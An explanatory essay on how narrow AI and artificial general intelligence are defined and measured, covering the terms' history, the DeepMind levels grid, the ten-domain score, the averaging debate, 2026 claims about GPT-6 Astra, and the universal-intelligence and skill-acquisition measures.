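# The boundary between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence, and human understanding as a test for it

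## How "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" came to be separate terms

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for one task or a limited family of tasks. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, gives as examples systems that recognize zip codes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with broad competence across many kinds of task, and most people who use the term compare that breadth with a human's. People agree on this much, but they dispute how broad a system must be and whether breadth is even the right thing to look at. They disagree partly because the two terms developed as opposites in an argument over what the field of AI was for.

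### The first aim and the turn to single tasks

The word "general" would have been redundant for the founders of the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave AI its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten men could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

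The optimism lasted for some time. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that within three to eight years a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. In an essay for *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) quotes both forecasts and contrasts them with the systems of the following decades, which could do only a single task or a few related ones, such as phone software that transcribes speech but cannot answer it intelligently. Wang (2007), a longtime researcher in the area, writes in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream research moved to special-purpose work in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem was difficult.

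The goal also shrank. Researchers learned that winning at chess is much easier for a machine than folding laundry, and later definitions of AGI, as Mitchell observes, cover only "cognitive tasks". They leave out physical tasks such as greasing a car, which Minsky had included in his description of an intelligent machine.

### Strong and weak AI

People often confuse the distinction between narrow and general AI with an older one between "weak" and "strong" AI, which Searle (1980) drew in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle's terms name views about computers rather than kinds of machine. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind, with understanding and other cognitive states. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment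 that philosophers now call the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The man does everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

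Searle's argument about strong AI does not depend on how many tasks a machine can do. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. A believer in strong AI would credit even this very narrow program with real understanding. On Searle's argument, a machine that could do every job on Earth might still have no mind. The argument also does not depend on whether people understand the machine, since the man in the room understands his rules but not the Chinese.

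### The phrase and its revival

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" known to the term's later promoters is in Mark Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. It warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could upset the balance between military powers. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. These systems need not be conscious, so a machine could meet Gubrud's definition without having a mind in Searle's sense.

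In the same paper, Gubrud reports the worry that AI systems of human-equivalent ability, once they help to improve themselves, will set off an "explosion of intelligence that transcends our understanding". In this account, people may stop being able to understand machines after the machines reach the human level, but this is not part of what makes the machines general.

The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were struggling to title a book they were editing on powerful, broadly capable AI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. Goertzel did not love the term but liked the alternatives less. He heard of Gubrud's paper only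 some years later.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel had two objections to "strong". Its natural opposite is "weak", which seemed a needless insult to the makers of Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. And Searle had already given the phrase a meaning. (Goertzel paraphrases that meaning loosely, as the view that we should assume a mind wherever a system behaves as if it had one. Searle's version concerns what the right program would actually bring about, whatever anyone ought to assume.)

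"Narrow AI" was the one of Kurzweil's two terms that remained in use. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel applied it to programs that show intelligence "in one or another specialized area", such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving and algebra. They described AGI as solving a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and controlling itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Gubrud's earlier definition did not include this inner life. The early definitions therefore differ on whether AGI needs one, and anyone who appeals to the term's original meaning has to choose between them.

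### The dispute over the label

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Mitchell says that after Deep Blue, some researchers used "AGI" to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines, which they felt their colleagues had lost sight of. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, told the same magazine that the term was "a pejorative". In Bryson's view, it arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people whose limited aims were, by implication, frivolous.

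The founding texts support both accounts. Wang, writing as an AGI researcher, agrees with Mitchell that for many in the field the "G" merely distinguishes the original AI from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name. But the working title "Real AI" clearly implied that other researchers were making something less than real AI. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) also introduced *Artificial general intelligence* with Minsky's remark that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". AGI researchers met with scorn too. Goertzel told the journalist George Musser that in the 1990s people who talked about building thinking machines got a reputation as nutcases. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) doubts that the field ever gave up its original ambition, since human-level intelligence is what drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years. If Brooks is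 right, many people working on specific problems still had human-level intelligence in mind.

The hurt feelings reflect a factual disagreement about whether work on narrow problems adds up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel thought it helped less than most people believed, because the best way to build one ability in isolation is often a poor way to build it inside an integrated system. Bryson points out that narrow projects such as game-playing later helped advance machine intelligence. The record since then favors Bryson. Wang, who works on a rival design, describes the large companies' approaches to AGI as extensions of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) or combinations of existing techniques. None of the integrated designs in the Goertzel and Pennachin volume has matched the results of those approaches.

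### Definitions, tests and indicators

A definition of AGI states what AGI is. A test is a procedure for deciding whether a system qualifies, and an indicator is evidence that makes it more or less likely that the system qualifies, without settling the question. Measles, for example, is defined as infection with a particular virus. The test is a laboratory analysis of a blood sample, and a rash is only an indicator because many other illnesses cause one.

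Gubrud's sentence about taking the place of the human brain is a definition in this sense. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak according to *Scientific American*, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A high score on the bar exam is only an indicator, and Mitchell considers it a poor one because such exams cannot distinguish flexible ability from the repetition of training data. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

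A criterion, unlike an indicator, is a condition that its proposer thinks settles the question. Criteria vary in strength and are usually sorted by whether they are necessary, sufficient, or both. For a woman to be a grandmother, having a child is necessary but not sufficient, because many mothers have no grandchildren. Having a daughter who is a mother is sufficient but not necessary, because the grandchild may be a son's. Having a child who has a child is both, so it can serve as a definition.

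Pennachin and Goertzel argue that passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in typed conversation, is sufficient for AGI but not necessary. A very intelligent machine without a human body could still give itself away when asked about having the flu. They mention Searle's Chinese room as the famous argument against sufficiency, though it concerns whether a machine understands, not how much it can do. Refuting a claim that a condition is sufficient requires a system that meets the condition but is plainly not general, while refuting a claim that it is necessary requires a plainly general system that fails it.

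### Networks, representations and abstractions

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made up of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before and computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights w and the offset b are adjustable, and f is a fixed, simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. To train the network, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts them all slightly. After many rounds, the network can do the task. A large network has billions of weights, and no programmer chose their values one by one. By contrast, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver without a neural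 network so that a person could read all of its reasoning.

While a network processes an input, its units take on particular values. A pattern in those values is an internal representation if it stands for some feature of the input and later layers use it. For example, a chess network might receive only a list of which piece stands on which square. A combination of values in its middle layers might be high whenever the side to move is in check and low otherwise, and the network's choice of move might depend on that combination. The network would then represent check, even if nobody gave it the concept.

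An abstraction is a representation that drops detail and keeps what is useful across many cases. King safety in chess is an example. Two positions can differ in the placement of every piece, yet in both, White's king stands behind broken pawns with the enemy queen close by. A player who thinks "my king is unsafe" ignores the exact squares and keeps what helps in choosing the next move, such as offering a trade of queens. The Dartmouth proposal already listed abstractions as a separate problem and called for machine methods of forming them. King safety is a human idea that players name and teach, but a network could in principle group positions in another way that works just as well and matches no idea any player has had.

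Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model represents and computes internally. They look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, or train a small second model to detect a feature, such as check in chess, from the network's internal values. They also alter those values to test whether the output changes as they predicted, because a network can contain information it never uses. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings or its results, so the same network may be opaque to its users but partly clear to a specialist.

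### AGI and superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea is older than the phrase "AGI". In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes and revisits this passage. Some writers treat superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article on future war, equates both with strong AI, which also loses Searle's distinction.

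Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats level of skill and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. An idea that no person can grasp might therefore come from very high skill at one thing rather than from generality.

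One proposal nevertheless draws the line at the limits of human understanding. Under this comprehension criterion, a system is AGI once it builds and uses abstractions that humans cannot understand. The proposal has no canonical author, and its parts come from several writers. Whether it holds as a boundary depends on whether its condition is necessary for AGI as well as sufficient.

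## Criteria based on how many tasks a system can do, and how well

The most widely used definitions of AGI depend on how many kinds of task a machine can do and how well it does them compared with people, not on whether anyone understands the machine. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI". They argued that a good definition should concern a system's capabilities and leave out the processes that produce them, so a machine could qualify without thinking like a person or being conscious. Their reason was partly practical, since researchers have no agreed way to check a machine for consciousness but can check whether it completes a task. They allowed that interpretability research may one day make processes measurable too.

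Anyone who defines AGI by performance has to choose which tasks count, how many of them a system must do, how well it must do them, and which people to compare it with.

### Paid work

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed something similar in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass his "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of these jobs they can do measures progress toward human-level AI. *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the California research institute MIRI, ranks this test as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as people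 do and earns a degree.

The definition in OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's employment test can give different results for the same machine. A machine that matched the average worker in every job would pass Nilsson's test, but it would not be AGI under the charter, because it would outperform only the weaker half of the workforce. A machine that beat people at 60% of all work and was useless at the rest would be AGI under the charter, but only a little over halfway to passing Nilsson's test.

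A third proposal of this kind sets a single task. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on long, realistic tasks but consider profit too narrow a target.

Morris and colleagues grant that work offers a measure that applies to any machine, regardless of how it operates, but they see two problems with it. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. Laws or customs may also keep a capable system out of a job, so statistics on the jobs that machines have taken over would understate what they can do. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says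 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she sees no reason why any of that should set the threshold for general intelligence.

The standard also changes as machines improve. Observatories once paid people to do arithmetic by hand, which was valuable work until machines made it almost free. If "economically valuable work" means work people are currently paid for, then each job that machines take over eventually leaves the list, leaving only the work people still do better. A list of jobs from a fixed year would solve this, but the charter does not include one.

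### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues wanted a scheme that did not depend on the labor market. They also wanted to answer the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is essential. But a model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong has breadth without enough skill, so they graded breadth and skill separately.

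Their grid has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. "Narrow" means a clearly defined task or set of tasks. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including the learning of new skills. They filled the cells with examples, which they described as approximate:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small jobs through a website |
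| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
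| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | none yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of adults who are fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall.

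According to "Levels of AGI", "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and OpenAI's charter definition fits "Virtuoso AGI", two levels higher. A system could therefore be AGI in the usual sense for years before it met the charter's definition.

The narrow column is also relevant to the comprehension criterion. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can, but Morris and colleagues still classify it as narrow because it does nothing else. On their grid, surpassing every human at one task does not bring a machine closer to AGI.

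They did not list the tasks in the "wide range", and they declined to say what share of them a system must master. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people count as generally intelligent even though each person's abilities are uneven. In practice, this makes AGI easier to rule out than to establish. Testers can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. To show that it qualifies, testers have to keep inventing new tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter.

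The grid has another weakness, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out. Performance comes in six levels, but a system is either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They hold that generality is a matter of degree and that nobody can forecast a system's impact without knowing how general it is. Above a zero point for systems that can do nothing, they propose five grades:

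- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that draw on different abilities, for example language, logic and creative work
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 on their five-grade scale, which picks up differences that the grid misses. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go, would presumably be a G.2, but the grid puts it in the same column as AlphaGo. This is a flaw in the grid more than in the idea behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wider or narrower. A bigger problem, which the five grades don't solve either, is that one needs a list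 of human cognitive domains to tell whether a system has reached G.4.

### Ten domains with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and names ten abilities. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the economics writer Benjamin Todd contrasts this list with the vague "wide range" of tasks in DeepMind's earlier paper, and considers it the main advance. The 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models. They deliberately leave money out of the definition because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

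The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and took each group as the sign of an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, gave each a weight of 10%, and described the tasks a system must do in each. A system that does all of them scores 100%, which is their threshold for AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with up to ten points per domain:

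| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has just learned. A typical task is to summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before. In retrieval, both models came up with ideas quickly but got none of the four points for not making things up. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the official figures do not show how much progress later systems have made.

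The list determines which tasks count, but other people could have chosen different ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it omits six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and bodily movement, from a standard set of 16. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that two graders may reach different totals.

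They also set the threshold higher than their definition suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, and they say that a college degree does not imply this. A blind professor could not reach 100% without the points for visual processing, but we would not call the professor's intelligence narrow. So a full score cannot be necessary for general intelligence, though it may be good evidence of it. A lower threshold would include the professor, but someone would have to decide how low to set it.

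Tests made for people may also not measure the same thing in machines, as Morris and colleagues had warned two years earlier. A psychologist can learn a lot from a short test of repeating digits because, in people, a good score tends to go with good scores on other tests. Language models do not follow this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so a good result on one test is weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same result would be for a person.

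### What an average can hide

Adding up ten domain scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, and this allows a strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another. Take a system that scores 100% in nine domains and 1% in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 100 + 1) / 10 = 90.1%.

A system can have a total score close to AGI and still forget nearly everything it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system scores 0% for memory storage, and for this reason they recommend publishing all ten component scores.

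The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 63%.

A system that scored 63% in every domain would have arithmetic and geometric means of 63%, so the gap between 90 and 63 comes entirely from the unevenness of the scores. If the score in the weak domain falls to zero, the geometric mean is also zero, no matter how good the other nine scores are.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this idea to the two OpenAI models, using a family of averages that includes the arithmetic and geometric means and stricter ones that lower the score more for weak domains. GPT-5 scored 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the strictest average in the range. (Fourati quotes 58% as the published total, but the scores in the current version of the paper add up to 57%.) Fourati's own measure averages over the whole range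 and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The 16% depends on how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced each zero with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times smaller would have lowered the 16% to about 10% with no change in GPT-5. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault of barely reacting to a real improvement. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54%.

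The right average for measuring AGI depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati thinks they mostly cannot, because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar view of engineers' workarounds. A model can reread a very long text each time it answers instead of storing memories, but they judge that this takes too much computation and becomes too unreliable when a task builds on weeks of experience.

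People with profound amnesia, however, can lose the ability to form lasting memories and still converse, reason and solve problems. A geometric mean of their scores across domains would be near zero. They are badly impaired, but it would be strange to say that they have no general intelligence. A zero in one domain is a good reason to doubt that a system can do a person's job, but a weaker reason to call it narrow.

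### GPT-6 Astra under several criteria

These choices drew public attention in September 2026, when Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang greeted OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the arrival of AGI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later date the creation of AGI to this model. Huang runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI. Both had made weaker claims within the previous year. According to R&D World, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there". Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but by a modest definition that required only an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

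The AGI Society, which organizes the field's research conference, responded by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. But nobody had tried it on several of the other proposed tests, and the Society found no test that researchers generally accept. The Society also cautioned against crediting one system with another's work. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra's role was to formalize and verify it.

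Whether Astra was AGI depended on the criterion. Under OpenAI's charter, it had to outperform people at most valuable work, which test scores of this kind do not measure. On the DeepMind grid, Astra's mathematics would rank very high, but its overall level depends on how it does at most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of these tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues had not given it an official score, and a score of 100% looks unlikely. The consulting firm Forrester notes that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. This is the weakness that gave GPT-5 its zero.

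Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* nonetheless concludes that Astra is AGI. It applies a definition the firm published in August 2025, under which AGI is software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Astra had written its own software libraries in the middle of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Forrester judged that it had reached "competent" AGI, the lowest of four stages. Forrester deserves credit for fixing its criteria a year in advance. But it describes a system at this stage as effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Most people would call that narrow AI, and it fits badly with Forrester's requirement that AGI work across domains.

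Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said Astra was not AGI. He took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson did not believe Astra was AGI either, but mainly because she saw no definition stable enough to judge it by. Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". As a test, Marcus pointed to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen. A system must complete at least eight to pass. Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped write the definition with ten domains, and several of his ten tasks seem to require superintelligence.

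The people in this exchange disagreed about what AGI requires, but hardly anyone disputed what Astra had done. Information Age reports that Brockman pointed to the ARC-AGI-3 result. Walsh accepted the result but replied that the test measures one part of intelligence. The foundation that runs the test called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming AGI. Forrester used the same result to argue that AGI was here.

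*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) studied this pattern more systematically, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The DeepMind levels, the ten domains and definitions based on learning did not. Economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that machines were actually replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might sort some of them differently. But the main result hardly depends on fine judgments, because the definitions measure such different things.

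### Whether to keep the term

It may be better to stop asking whether a system is AGI if the answer depends on the definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although OpenAI's president was announcing the AGI era at about the same time. Toner argues more fully, comparing AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From far away, the cloud looked like a single point, and for years a loose idea of AGI was enough because every existing system was plainly narrow. People could also expect steady progress to satisfy all the definitions at about the same time. But AI abilities have turned out very uneven, so a system can meet one definition many years before another. Toner says the best systems are now inside the cloud. Today, "AGI" may mean a chatbot that can use tools, an AI that could run civilization without humans, or a conscious machine that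 works exactly like a brain, depending on who is speaking.

Toner would rather people name the milestone they care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. She accepts "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, because although the term is as vague as "AGI", those systems are still distant enough for a vague term to identify them.

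Forrester replies that a company will make different plans if it writes "competent AGI" on its whiteboard instead of "frontier model". This may be true, but it is a weak defense of the term, because a plain account of what Astra can do would give the company better reasons for its plans. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives a better reply. It accepts that researchers and policymakers talk past each other, and attributes this to poor measurement. It argues that existing tests do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance, and it proposes building better tests while keeping AGI as the goal.

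The two positions are closer than they look. Toner objects to people using "AGI" without saying what they mean, and that objection does not apply to someone who says "Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid" or gives ten domain scores. Better tests can make each definition more exact, but they cannot determine which one to adopt. One milestone on Toner's list, AI that is as adaptable as humans, cannot be measured by counting the tasks a system can already do. Testing for it requires watching the system learn something new.

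## Criteria based on learning new tasks and forming new abstractions

Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, but if the rules had changed, Kasparov would still have played well, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this example to show that specialized systems lack the ability to adapt to situations nobody prepared them for. Several researchers define general intelligence by this ability. They focus on how a system becomes competent and treat a list of the tasks it can already do as only indirect evidence.

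### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter compared the definitions of intelligence that psychologists had given. They condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

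- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from it.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
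- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to work out the rules from the observations and rewards. The ability to learn therefore raises V in far more environments than any single skill does.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally, and they favored simple ones on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58.

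This example compares a simple learning program with a chess computer, assuming that only three environments exist. The numbers are invented, and real environments would have much longer programs.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the "up" button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate between "up" and "down" | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0 |
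| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/16 = 0.1625. The chess computer scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001, although it plays chess perfectly and the learner cannot play.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They rank AIXI highest. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, favors the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where to rank people, but thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialized for signals from the human senses.

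No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical way to estimate it. The formula also has no threshold at which an agent becomes AGI. The score depends only on behavior, so an agent that nobody understands scores the same as a transparent one that behaves identically.

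### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists call the idealized computer that runs the language the reference machine. The choice of machine normally matters little, because adding a translator program of fixed length converts one language to another, so a switch changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the complexity K is an exponent, so a change of 10 bits makes a weight 1,024 times larger or smaller.

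The two programs' ranking reverses in a language where chess is a built-in command of 1 bit and the two button games need 11 and 12 bits. The chess computer then scores 1/2 and the learner scores 0.9/2,048 + 0.8/4,096, or about 0.0006, although both programs play exactly as before.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the reversal can be as extreme as one likes. In one environment they construct, the agent's first action brings either the highest reward forever ("heaven") or none ("hell"). They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001. Whatever AIXI does first, there is a machine on which that action leads to hell. They also proved that for any computable behavior, even doing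 nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived. If the measure used an ordinary programming language instead, the learner would probably still score higher than Deep Blue. But nobody has found a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

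Other critics object to the preference for simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the ones that need 100 or fewer determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose weights for their ten domains. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment, but they still chose weights when they picked a weighting rule and a reference machine.

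### Intelligence as efficient learning

An agent can also score well on the formula without learning anything. Leike and Hutter note that it could store a long table of what AIXI would do and look up each action.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that a measure of intelligence should not reward this kind of preparation. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, engineers can produce great skill at any number of tasks in a system that can barely cope with anything new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes three things into account:

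- Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, such as knowledge that its designers built in.
- Experience is the practice and data it gets while learning.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in which it must use the skill differ from those it learned from.

Without the technical details, the measure is an average of this fraction over the tasks in the scope:

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

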